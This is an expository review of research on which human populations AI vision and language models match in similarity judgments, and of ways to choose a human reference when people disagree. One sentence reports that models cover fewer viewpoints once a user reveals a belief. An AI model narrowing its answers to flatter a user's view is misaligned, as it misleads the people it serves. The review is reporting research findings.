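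Random noise in the scans can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on each person's responses to other pictures nearly reproduced the brain data's pattern of who resembled whom, with a correlation of 0.82. Some of that pattern may come from the quality of the recordings, since two people with clear signals will look more alike than two with noisy ones. Eight people are also too few to rule out a moderate link between individual brain responses and perceived similarity, and Chong and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues that found one.

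However, DreamSim, a model of other people's judgments, matched the eight participants' arrangements better than their own measured brain responses did, even before it was adjusted to each participant.

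## Whose perception do existing models match?

A model can match one population's judgments more closely than another's for at least three reasons. Its training images and text may come mostly from that population, the question may be in that population's language, or its developers may have adjusted it to judgments from that population, as with AligNet. Most of the direct evidence concerns language models, because researchers can ask them the same questions that psychologists ask people.

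### Which humans does GPT resemble?

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, object to claims that language models respond like "humans" without saying which humans. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, a thousand times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and similarity to the model was −0.70.

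In their abstract, Atari and colleagues attribute this figure to "cognitive psychological tasks", but it comes from the survey, which asks about topics such as religion, trust and politics. A model can share Americans' opinions on those topics and still pair the cow with the grass. Resemblance to the model also rose with a country's wealth (correlation 0.85) and internet use (0.69), so distance from American culture may not be the cause.

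Their triad task is closer to the judgments that alignment researchers collect. They asked the model 1,100 times about 20 sets of three words, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Among the 31 human populations compared, people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland came closest to the model's average preference for thematic pairs.

Participants from all but one of these populations took the test on a psychology website, so the samples may not represent their countries. The comparison also uses a single average for each population, so a model could match the Dutch average and still give thematic answers on quite different triads than Dutch participants did.

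### Asking in Chinese

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave a triad task to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each model 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The average scores for the four combinations follow from the figures they report. A higher score means more thematic pairs:

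| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

GPT-4o, the American model, gave more thematic answers than ERNIE, the Chinese one, in both languages, which is the reverse of the difference between American and Chinese people. Hu and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the prompt's language (the averages across both models were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English), but the two models shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions. GPT-4o gave more thematic answers in Chinese, as many of Ji's bilingual students did, and ERNIE gave fewer.

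The study tested only one model from each country, so its results can't show that country caused the difference between the models. It also had no human participants, so it doesn't show which population either model is closest to. Running a model 100 times measures how much its output varies and isn't equivalent to testing 100 people. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that changing a prompt's formatting can shift a model's answers more than cultural differences shift people's.

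They also had the models describe pictures, because earlier studies had found that Japanese participants mention more of the background than Americans do. ERNIE's descriptions included 12.3 objects on average and GPT-4o's included 8.7, but English prompts led to slightly more objects than Chinese ones. The count included foreground objects too, so a wordier description would score higher whatever it focused on.

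Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, compared how English speakers, Chinese speakers and five language models interpret the words for "this" and "that", which depend on where things are in relation to the people talking. The two groups of speakers differed, but the models showed no such difference and reasoned in an English-centred way in both languages. Translating a prompt into another language is therefore not a reliable way to obtain its speakers' judgments.

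### Blue in English and Russian

The best evidence that a prompt's language can have a human-like effect comes from colour naming. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chose one of 15 names, in English or Russian, for each of the 330 colours of the World Color Survey. It received the colours as hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers gave the same task to 103 British and 51 Russian people, who saw the colours on a screen.

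The comparison used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings of the colours are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers and 0.54 against the Russian speakers. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 in both languages. Two groups of English speakers from different studies scored about 0.73 against each other, well above GPT-4's score in either language.

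In Russian, GPT-4 distinguished light blue (*goluboy*) from dark blue (*siniy*), as Russian speakers do, but its light blue covered more colours and its dark blue fewer. *Goluboy* was its most frequent name for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for the Russian participants.

This experiment tested naming. GPT-4 had to choose from Russian names, so it could hardly avoid a distinction that those names contain. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 also rates two blues as less similar when asked in Russian. Marjieh and colleagues collected colour similarity ratings from GPT-4, which correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, but they compared languages only for names. Collecting similarity ratings in both languages would be an easy next step.

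A larger study of newer models covered only English. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the same 330 colours. Many did not reproduce the English system, although Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close. Two models produced categories that looked more like those of small languages in the World Color Survey. These models probably did not learn the categories from speakers of those languages, since a model that makes fewer distinctions than English will tend to resemble a language with fewer colour words.

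Some of the models' resemblance to people doesn't depend on copying a particular language. Imel and Zaslavsky assigned made-up words to colours at random, showed a model some examples, and had it label all the colours. They then used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. Over several rounds the categories became more like those of human languages, although the researchers never told the model that the items were colours.

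Language still influences models that process images. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed patches of colour to several models that handle both images and text, and asked for names in ten languages. The models had 22 names in common in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. The researchers attribute the differences to uneven training data. However, the counts include only names that every model used, so a single model with poor Italian would also lower the Italian count.

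Even a correct translation can refer to the wrong colours. For *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected colour names from speakers of English, French, Greek and Himba. They estimate that naming the whole range of colours takes 32 names in British English and seven in Himba. They also tested a language model on translating such names and found a gap between its accuracy with the words and its accuracy with the colours they stand for.

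### Does instruction tuning make models more human?

Imel and Zaslavsky also followed one model, Olmo 2, through its training. Its agreement with English colour names rose only slightly while it learned from large amounts of text. Most of the improvement came later, during instruction tuning, when developers train a model to follow instructions.

Something similar holds for objects. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had 77 models judge triplets of words for 128 of the THINGS objects, with 35,000 judgments from each model. Models with instruction tuning matched the THINGS workers' map significantly better than those without it. Training on images as well as text made little difference.

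One explanation is that instruction tuning moves a model towards the habits of the people who write and rate the training examples. But tuning also makes a model better at answering the question it was asked, and a model that misunderstands the task won't resemble any population. Scoring the same models against a second population would help to separate these explanations. Understanding the task better should raise the match with both populations, while learning the raters' habits should raise it more for people like the raters.

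### The motorcycle or the beach?

Vision-language models take an image and some text and produce text. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (Sabir, Gasper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models describe pictures differently in Japanese and English. The researchers selected about 5,000 photographs with clearly detectable objects from COCO, a standard collection, and had several models caption them. GPT-4o then classified each caption by whether it began with the main object or the background. For one photograph, GPT-4o's English caption starts with a motorcycle parked near a beach, while its Japanese caption starts with the beach.

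GPT-4o began with the background in 19.8 percent of its English captions and 28.6 percent of its Japanese ones, a difference in the direction that the theory of analytic and holistic thought predicts. But VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, did so in only 16.9 percent of its Japanese captions, less often than GPT-4o did in English.

The obvious problem is grammar. In Japanese, a phrase that describes a noun comes before it, so a direct translation of "a motorcycle on a beach" mentions the beach first. Sabir and colleagues checked how much this matters by running existing human captions through machine translation:

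| Captions | Begin with the background |
|---|---|
| English, written by people | 12.3% |
| The same captions, machine-translated into Japanese | 27.5% |
| Japanese, by people | 27.5% |
| The same captions, machine-translated into English | 16.3% |

Translating the captions, without anyone looking at the photographs again, reproduced the whole difference between the English and Japanese captions. It also shifted the result by more than the 9-point gap between GPT-4o's English and Japanese captions. Sabir and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce cultural behaviour from their training data, but word order would explain the main result equally well.

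Relying on GPT-4o to classify the captions is another weakness. Three native Japanese speakers classified 200 captions and found that 17.75 percent of GPT-4o's Japanese captions began with the background, compared with 29 percent under GPT-4o's classification. If GPT-4o overcounts these captions in Japanese but not in English, that error could account for the entire difference between the languages.

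The choice of photographs made the largest difference. On a set of photographs from Japan, GPT-4o began with the background in 57.6 percent of its English captions and 73.4 percent of its Japanese ones. Anyone comparing two models would therefore need to use the same pictures for both, and ideally a task without captions. For example, a model could be given a picture of a motorcycle on a beach and choose which is more like it, the same motorcycle in a car park or a bicycle on the same beach.

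Captions might still influence how a model represents images. Sabir and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which found that captions in languages such as Japanese and Korean tend to cover more attributes and relationships than English captions. Many vision models, including AligNet's teacher, learn from images paired with text. If English captions rarely mention some feature of a scene, a model trained on them may be less likely to distinguish scenes that differ in that feature. This effect would come from what people mention rather than what they see.

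### Recognizing a sweet from India

Research on culture in vision-language models mostly tests their cultural knowledge. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, observe that existing benchmarks test whether models can identify objects, places and practices. A model could do this without perceiving as members of a culture do, just as a Londoner can learn to recognize the dishes in a Himba village and still see rectangles in the Coffer figure.

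The same limit applies to work on culture-sensitive neurons, units in a network that respond more to material from one culture than from others. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for them in three models, using English questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. One picture shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery.

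They recorded how often each neuron was active on questions about each culture. Their own method ranks neurons by the difference between their highest and second-highest activation rates. A neuron that is active 30 percent of the time on questions about India and 12 percent of the time on questions about the next-highest culture has a margin of 18 points. When the researchers switched off the top 1 percent of neurons for one culture, the models got worse at questions about that culture but mostly kept their accuracy on the others.

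This is good evidence that some neurons matter more for knowledge about particular cultures. But Zhao and colleagues examined only the part of each model that produces the answer, not the part that first turns the picture into numbers. Their results therefore can't show whether the similarities between pictures in a model match those that one population perceives.

Knowledge can still affect similarity judgments. A model that doesn't recognize tilgul might place it near pebbles, while someone who grew up eating it would pair it with cake. Teaching the model what tilgul is could correct this without changing how much weight it gives to kind, colour or setting.

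### What could THINGS pass on?

For a model to acquire a group-specific bias from THINGS, other people must judge differently from the workers, and the triplets must have given the workers regular occasion to show the habit. The table rates both conditions:

| Habit of judgment | Do groups differ? | Would a model adjusted to THINGS acquire it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing things of one kind rather than things from one scene | Shown for Americans and Chinese, but modest | Likely |
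| Giving weight to differences between red and green | Shown for people with and without colour-vision deficiency | Likely |
| Overlooking ecological relationships between animals | Shown for Michigan students and the Itzaj, though expertise may explain it | Likely |
| Judging objects by appearance because they are unfamiliar | Likely | Likely |
| Separating colours where English words do | Shown for colour chips | Conjectural |
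| Giving little weight to the background | Shown for descriptions of pictures | Conjectural |
| Misjudging size because of surrounding shapes | Shown for the Ebbinghaus illusion | Conjectural |
| Seeing rectangles before circles | Shown for the Coffer figure | Conjectural |

Nothing in the last column counts as shown, because that would require comparing an adjusted model with people from another population. The conjectural entries are doubtful because judgments about photographs of ordinary objects seldom depend on the differences involved. No THINGS worker had to compare the sizes of two circles, and few triplets depend on the boundary between blue and green.

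### A test with two populations

Neither Muttenthaler and colleagues nor Studdiford and colleagues report scores for separate populations, and the THINGS data don't identify any. The missing experiment would have people from several populations judge the same triplets of photographs, with instructions in their own language. Researchers would then score a model against each population, before and after adjusting it to THINGS.

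The "before" model should be one that has copied AligNet's teacher without the adjustment, so that any gain comes from the human judgments. Each population also needs its own noise ceiling, because people may agree with one another more in one place than in another. Here are some invented results, as percentages of answers matched:

| Population | Before | After | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
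| Americans | 45 | 62 | 68 |
| Second population | 45 | 55 | 66 |

The adjustment raises the model's score by 17 points for the Americans but only 10 for the second population. The adjusted model covers 83 percent of the distance from guessing (33 percent) to the ceiling for the Americans, and 67 percent for the second population. Equal gains would suggest that the model had learned something both populations share. A drop in the second population's score would mean that the adjustment had moved the model away from that population's judgments.

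A smaller gain would not be enough to show that the two populations perceive similarity differently. Some participants might not recognize the objects, or might be unused to online tests, as some of the Vietnamese participants in Le's study were. Researchers could repeat some triplets to check each person's consistency, and ask people afterwards to identify the objects. They could also fit a second adjustment to the second population's own answers, using an equal amount of data from each group. If this version predicted new answers from that population better than the American version did, something systematic would be missing from the THINGS judgments.

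The triplets should include a random sample and a set chosen to reveal the habits listed in the table, since random triplets rarely reveal them.

The experiment need not be large. If exactly one of the two versions of the model agrees with the person on 40 percent of answers, about 6,600 answers from each population would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in gain by the usual statistical standards. That is 330 people per population judging 20 triplets each, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Recruiting them would be easy online in many countries but much harder in places like the Himba villages.

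Language models would be a poor substitute for these participants. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had GPT-4o rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. A map built from its ratings was better at predicting how people classify rocks than a map built from human ratings. This may be because the model's ratings were less noisy, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But less noise doesn't make the ratings representative of any particular population. Replacing people with the five models that treated "this" and "that" alike in English and Chinese would have hidden a difference that people showed.

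## How could a human reference be chosen when people differ?

Because people judge similarity differently, a developer has to choose what the model should match. The developer can keep one convenient sample and identify it, sample many populations and weight them, or train only on judgments that the populations share. Other options are to give the model a setting for each group or person, train it to predict the spread of answers, or let the context determine which kind of similarity counts.

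Many of the tools for choosing a human reference come from research on language models, where raters disagree about politics, religion and offensive comments. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys this work and separates two questions that it often mixes: what a model should do about disagreement, and whose judgments define success. Naming or weighting a sample settles only whose judgments count. The other approaches mostly settle what the model does when people disagree, so a developer will usually have to combine one of them with a named or weighted sample.

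### One triplet, six approaches

Take the cow, the chicken and the grass again, with the two invented groups from the discussion of pooling. Group A pairs the cow with the chicken 80 percent of the time, and group B does so 30 percent of the time. Both groups otherwise pair the cow with the grass. Suppose that A makes up 30 percent of the population but 90 percent of the model's expected users, and that everyone in the convenient sample belongs to A.

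| Approach | Pair that the model treats as most alike |
|---|---|
| One named sample | Cow and chicken |
| Many populations, weighted by headcount | Cow and grass (only 45% for cow and chicken) |
| Many populations, weighted equally | Cow and chicken (55%) |
| Many populations, weighted by expected users | Cow and chicken (75%) |
| Training only where groups agree | No target, so it depends on the original network and the other triplets |
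| A setting for each group | Cow and chicken for A, cow and grass for B |
| Spread of answers | Both, with a probability for each |
| Context | Perhaps cow and chicken next to a duck, and cow and grass next to a hay bale |

If both groups paired the cow with the chicken 80 percent of the time, the choice of sample, weights or group setting would make no difference.

### Keep the sample and name it

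The easiest approach is to keep the data unchanged and describe their source accurately. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), which scores models on a vocabulary test for children, specifies that its human comparison data come from 145 English-speaking children. Similarly, a developer could describe a vision model as matched to 12,340 Mechanical Turk workers, probably mostly American, who judged photographs of 1,854 objects.

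Describing the sample takes almost no effort and tells other researchers which populations they still need to test. It may be enough for a product whose users resemble the raters. But a description doesn't help anyone whose judgments differ from the sample's, and people who reuse the data tend to leave the description out, as happened with the map built from the THINGS choices. Putting the population in the dataset's name would make it harder to forget.

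### Whose answers should count, and for how much?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately sought a broad sample, collecting ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Two samples were meant to match the British and US censuses, and the other participants came from 33 smaller national studies with quotas to balance the regions of the world. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater that omits their name.

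The ranking of the 21 chatbots depended on who was rating them. One chatbot ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. Compared with the choices of 100 representative Americans, those of 100 white Americans tended to suit the American sample as a whole better but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular chatbot had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so they saw.

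These ratings concern conversations, often about controversial subjects, so the size of the differences is little guide to how much people differ in judgments about cows and grass. For those judgments too, the choice of whom to sample can change which model wins, and a better average can hide a loss for a minority. PRISM's breadth was also limited, since everyone in it spoke English and the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

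Averaging the rates at which several populations give each answer requires someone to choose a weight for each population. Weighting by population size gives every person equal influence, but a small population then almost never changes the resulting answer. Weighting all populations equally gives small ones as much influence as large ones, but each member of a small population then has more influence than a member of a large one.

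The result of weighting groups equally also depends on how a researcher divides people into groups, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. Suppose a researcher splits group B into northern and southern halves, and both still pair the cow with the chicken 30 percent of the time. Nobody's answer has changed, but the equally weighted rate falls from 55 percent to (80 + 30 + 30) / 3, or about 47 percent, so the majority answer switches from the chicken to the grass.

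Weighting by expected users fits the model to the people who will use it, but it can also become self-fulfilling. If the model serves group B badly, people in B will stay away, and the next count of users will justify ignoring them.

A fourth rule is to minimize the loss of the worse-served group. In the example, raising the probability for cow and chicken above 50 percent makes the predictions worse for B, and lowering it below 50 percent makes them worse for A. At 50 percent, both groups have a loss of 0.69. This rule gives the same answer whether B is a tenth of the population or nine tenths.

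The choice of weights affects how researchers score models as well as how they train them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many of the viewpoints on a disputed question a language model's answer represents. They found six viewpoints on gun control among their American participants. An answer that represented only two of these, together held by about two thirds of the participants, would score 0.33 if all viewpoints counted equally and 0.66 if each were weighted by how many participants held it.

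Statistics can show what follows from each rule and how uncertain each group's rate is. They can't determine which rule to use, because each rule sets a different target and a model can match any of them perfectly. The choice depends on whether a developer should treat people equally, treat groups equally, put customers first or protect whoever would fare worst. This is an ethical choice, and a developer makes it even by accepting whatever mix of people a crowdwork platform supplies.

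A research team can at least let others choose the reference by publishing each answer with the rater's population, so that they can apply their own weights. They may find that most triplets have the same majority answer under every rule, which would leave only the rest to debate.

### Train only where groups agree

A developer could avoid having to weight different populations by dropping the triplets on which those populations disagree. This would probably remove few triplets, since few random ones offer a choice between grouping things by kind and grouping them by scene. The model would still learn most of what people share, and the developer wouldn't impose one group's habits on another.

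Fitting a matrix to the agreed triplets can also change the model's answers on the contested ones, because the matrix moves every picture, including the cow, the chicken and the grass. If people everywhere pair a cow with a horse rather than with a chair, training on this may pull animals together and so push the model towards pairing the cow with the chicken rather than the grass. A penalty could hold the model to its original answers on contested triplets, but those answers come from the images and captions that the network first learned from, so they aren't neutral either.

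Agreement is also hard to establish. Testing each triplet separately would take hundreds of raters per triplet, so a developer would have to compare types of triplet instead. And groups that agree with each other may still differ from people who weren't asked. Americans and Britons, for example, agreed with each other about the Coffer figure but differed from others.

This approach therefore makes most sense as a cautious first stage. Developers can use it to identify judgments that are fairly safe to train on, but they need another method for the rest.

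### A setting for each group or person

A model can also receive information about who is judging and adjust its answer. Wu and Bodhwani call this steerable pluralism, which means responding faithfully to a specified perspective. For similarity judgments, the perspective could be a set of weights on shared dimensions, as in INDSCAL.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that classifies online comments as toxic or acceptable. The program learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts their votes and averages them. It repeats this with other raters who fit, and takes the median of the averages.

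If such a program judged the cow triplet, a jury with six members from A and six from B would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for the chicken. With three from A and nine from B, the average would be 5.1, and the grass would usually win. Choosing the jury's composition amounts to weighting the groups, so the user still makes an ethical choice, but makes it openly and can change it without collecting new data.

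Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of raters. The moderators gave non-white raters 2.9 times as much representation as an existing dataset did, and non-binary raters 31.5 times as much. This changed 14 percent of the classifications. The program predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. It also predicted the combined ratings better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so modelling individuals doesn't have to make predictions of the average less accurate.

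The main danger of a setting based on a group label is that it will exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that 55 percent of Chinese raters and 46 percent of Americans pair the cow with the grass rather than the chicken. A model that gives each group's most common answer will choose the grass for every Chinese user and the chicken for every American, turning a difference of 9 percentage points into one of 100. If people then take the model's answers as evidence of how Chinese people think, a system meant to respect differences will reinforce a stereotype.

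Language models already do something like this when a prompt describes a person's background:

- *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers with two large surveys. Political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure is 1.5 percent, and in one case the simulated figure was about 67 percent.
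- *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that five of seven models exaggerated differences between groups when they received a short profile. Only two did so when they received a dialogue instead.
- In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), adding a rater's profile tended to raise a model's ratings of offensiveness whether or not the group in question really gave higher ratings. Models without instruction tuning did better, and moved towards the actual judgments of nearly every group.

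Labels can also have little effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tried to steer reward models, which score other models' answers during training, towards the opinions of particular demographic groups. Almost none of the effects were statistically significant, and most of the models matched the groups better without steering.

These failures come from prompting, where a model relies on what it already associates with the label. A setting learned from people's similarity judgments has better evidence behind it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise discusses training on a group's own data as a possibly more stable alternative to describing the group in a prompt. Wu and Bodhwani add a useful check for false differences between groups, which is to include questions that the groups answer alike.

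Small groups remain difficult because a few unusual raters can create an apparent difference. The standard remedy, partial pooling, mixes a group's own rate with the overall rate and gives the group's rate more weight as its sample grows. For instance, a developer might give the overall rate the weight of 20 raters. If ten people from group B have answered, with a rate of 30 percent, and the overall rate is 75 percent, the estimate for B is (10 × 30 + 20 × 75) / 30 = 60 percent. Pooling guards against false differences, but here it also moves the estimate for B to the wrong side of 50 percent, which only more answers from B can correct.

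Fitting the model to each person avoids the label, since the model can start from the average and adapt as the person answers. Someone from B who pairs the cow with the chicken then gets a model that does the same. But every new user has to supply judgments before the model fits them. A simpler option is to let users of any nationality choose between settings such as "by kind" and "by scene".

### Predict the spread of answers

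Training a model on probabilities, as AligNet does, already moves it from one answer towards a range of answers. Wu and Bodhwani use the term distributional pluralism for the goal of matching how often people in a particular population give each answer. With headcount weights, the model would give cow and chicken a probability of 45 percent and cow and grass 55 percent. A user could then see that people disagree, which wouldn't be visible if the model only chose the grass.

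*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting the spread of labels that people gave a piece of text and the label that each person gave. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict individual annotators' labels, then combined those predictions into a spread. The results were competitive with other ways of predicting the spread. A similarity dataset that records who gave each rating could therefore be used to predict both individual judgments and their spread.

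But the spread depends on the sample. It is 80 to 20 in the convenient sample and 45 to 55 by headcount, so predicting it still requires a choice of weights. Gordon and colleagues object that people who have to act on a classification usually need to know who disagrees and why, which a percentage doesn't show.

A good match to the overall spread can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a model reverses the preferences of two groups of equal size and still gets the average exactly right. The same could happen here if a model with group settings gave A a rate of 30 percent and B 80 percent, since the average would still be 55 percent.

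An overall error score can also hide a model's failure to predict rare answers. A common measure of error, total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and halves the result. Suppose people choose the three possible pairs 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, yet the model assigns no probability to an answer that one person in ten gives. Researchers should therefore report errors for each group and for uncommon answers as well as overall.

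When the range of answers matters more than how common each one is, a model could follow Overton pluralism, which requires it to present all the reasonable answers. This would suit the Coffer figure, where a good description mentions both the rectangles and the circles.

Current language models do poorly at representing the range of people's viewpoints. In Poole-Dayan's study, 1,208 Americans stated their views on a total of 60 questions, voted on each other's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Individual models covered between 35 and 41 percent of the viewpoints on average, and only 69 percent were covered by any of the eight models.

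A model may also narrow its answer to suit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes a way to test coverage without sorting people into groups or viewpoints. The method estimates the space that human responses occupy and checks which parts a model's responses reach. This would avoid some of the problems with labels, and the idea should transfer easily to similarity judgments.

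Post-training, the final stage of training a language model, may make both settings and spreads harder to achieve. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training methods, including instruction tuning, can make models worse at adapting to examples in a prompt and at matching a range of answers. It offers a training method that improves both. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that stronger training pressure leads to a greater loss of this adaptability. Instruction tuning also brings models closer to the THINGS workers' map, so a developer might improve the match to a pooled reference while making anyone else's judgments harder to obtain.

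Many systems eventually have to act on a single answer, even when people's judgments are split. A photo search can return several pictures, so someone who searches with a photograph of a cow could see both chickens and pastures.

### Let the context decide

Some disagreement may arise only because the question is vague. Two people who pair the cow differently might agree if a researcher asked which two things belong to the same kind, or which two they would find in the same place. A model that took the purpose of the comparison into account could satisfy both. Where the purpose is to judge something measurable, such as the length of the Müller-Lyer lines, a ruler can replace the human reference.

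The model by Born and colleagues, which compared the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart again when a picture of a deer was added, shows how this can work. It uses the added picture to produce a table of weights, then applies these to the other three pictures before comparing them.

A toy version needs only two weights. As before, let cow be (1, 0), chicken (0.7, 0.5) and grass (0.5, −0.1). Suppose that a picture of a duck produces the weights 1 and 1. Multiplying each item's numbers by the weights and adding the results gives 1 for cow, 1.2 for chicken and 0.4 for grass. The similarity of two items is the product of their results:

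| Accompanying picture | Weights | Cow and chicken | Cow and grass | Chicken and grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 1, 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hay bale | 1, −1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The grass is the odd one out with the duck, but the chicken is with the hay bale, even though the three original lists of numbers haven't changed. The real model starts with 768 numbers per picture, scales all the lists to the same length and uses 16 or 32 rows of weights.

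Born and colleagues trained it on about a million triplets. They compared it with the same networks without further adjustment, and with a version whose adjustment ignored the context. These are the percentages of human choices that each version predicted, for networks that had already been through AligNet training:

| Network | No further adjustment | Same adjustment for every context | Adjustment depends on context |
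|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Using the context added about 9 percentage points, but the earlier training still helped. The ViT network without AligNet scored 53.9 percent with the context, less than the AligNet version scored without the context.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because nobody in the original experiment picked an odd one out. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the central one. Born and colleagues combined those two with each of the six rejected pictures in turn and treated the rejected picture as the odd one out. The central picture, which serves as the context, therefore determined the answer. A model that doesn't receive it lacks information the participants used, so some of the gain comes from the design. The researchers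 acknowledge that people never judged whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other.

The context in this experiment is a picture, and the experiment doesn't address culture. Only one person judged each display, so we can't tell from the data how often two people would disagree in the same context. Two people looking at the same hay bale may still pair the cow differently, and the model's rule for turning a hay bale into weights comes from one pool of raters. In principle, a developer could combine this approach with personal settings by adding the person's earlier answers to the context, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

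### What would a broader reference cost?

Paying participants is the easy part of building a human reference. At $0.10 for 20 triplets, the 5.5 million choices collected for THINGS cost about $27,600, before any platform fees. Collecting one answer to each of the 1.06 billion possible triplets would cost about $5.3 million, but there is little reason to do so, since a map of the objects can predict most of the missing answers.

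Repeating the whole THINGS collection in ten populations would cost about $276,000 in wages at the original rate, which was low. PRISM paid £9 an hour, which came to £10.50 for the average participant and roughly £15,750 for 1,500 people. A targeted study would cost far less. At the THINGS rate, the 6,600 answers needed for the test in the previous section would cost $33 per population.

Reaching people outside the usual platforms is much more expensive, as two large projects on child development show. The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE) gives research teams around the world a shared set of tasks to use with children in their local populations. Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) describe pilot sites in Canada, Colombia and Germany in *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*.

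LEVANTE's *Open Call for Proposals 2026* offers up to $250,000 for a regular project, which typically has one site or one group of children, up to $600,000 for a large project, and up to $1 million for exceptional ones. These budgets pay for several years of testing children, so collecting judgments from adults should be cheaper. Still, the limit for a regular project is nearly ten times the entire wage bill for THINGS.

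*Speaking Every Child's Language* (Allums, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEVANTE is translating more than 16,000 words. Software produces a draft, professional translators correct it, and researchers at each site review it. Without these checks, a Spanish-speaking child might hear the word for a sports fan and have to find a picture of a ceiling fan. Even a correct translation can change how hard a question is. "Suede" was difficult for English-speaking children, but German children could guess it because the German word, *Wildleder*, contains the word for leather.

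An odd-one-out task with photographs needs far fewer words, but the wording still matters, because asking which things are "related" instead of "similar" could shift a whole population towards thematic answers. Translators would have to check that the question means the same everywhere, and test it on a few people first.

Researchers who adapted THINGS would also have to replace unfamiliar objects and add local ones. LEVANTE, for example, replaced American football with soccer because children in Colombia or Germany may not recognize the American ball. But changing the list of objects also changes the comparisons. A reasonable compromise would be a shared core of objects that people recognize at every site, plus a separate local set. The shared core would allow comparisons across sites, and the local set would let a model learn about things that Americans have no everyday word for.

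Identical pictures and careful translations aren't enough to make results comparable. LEVANTE's *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation* warns against directly comparing children's results between sites. At one pilot site, children used tablets in their classrooms, while at another, families volunteered through an online database and children used various devices at home. A similarity study that recruited students in one country and crowdworkers in another would have the same problem, because differences caused by age, schooling or screen size could be mistaken for cultural ones.

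ManyBabies, a network of more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries, encountered a related problem in its first study, which tested in 67 laboratories whether babies prefer the melodic speech adults often use with them. To keep the procedure uniform, every laboratory used recordings in North American English. Babies overall preferred this speech, but McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that the preference was stronger among those growing up with North American English, so the standard materials had favoured one population.

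ManyBabies also found that categories such as race, bilingualism and socioeconomic status are hard to apply consistently across countries, and researchers needed a separate project to work out how to record them. Anyone who wants to weight groups, or give each group its own setting, will face this problem before collecting any judgments.

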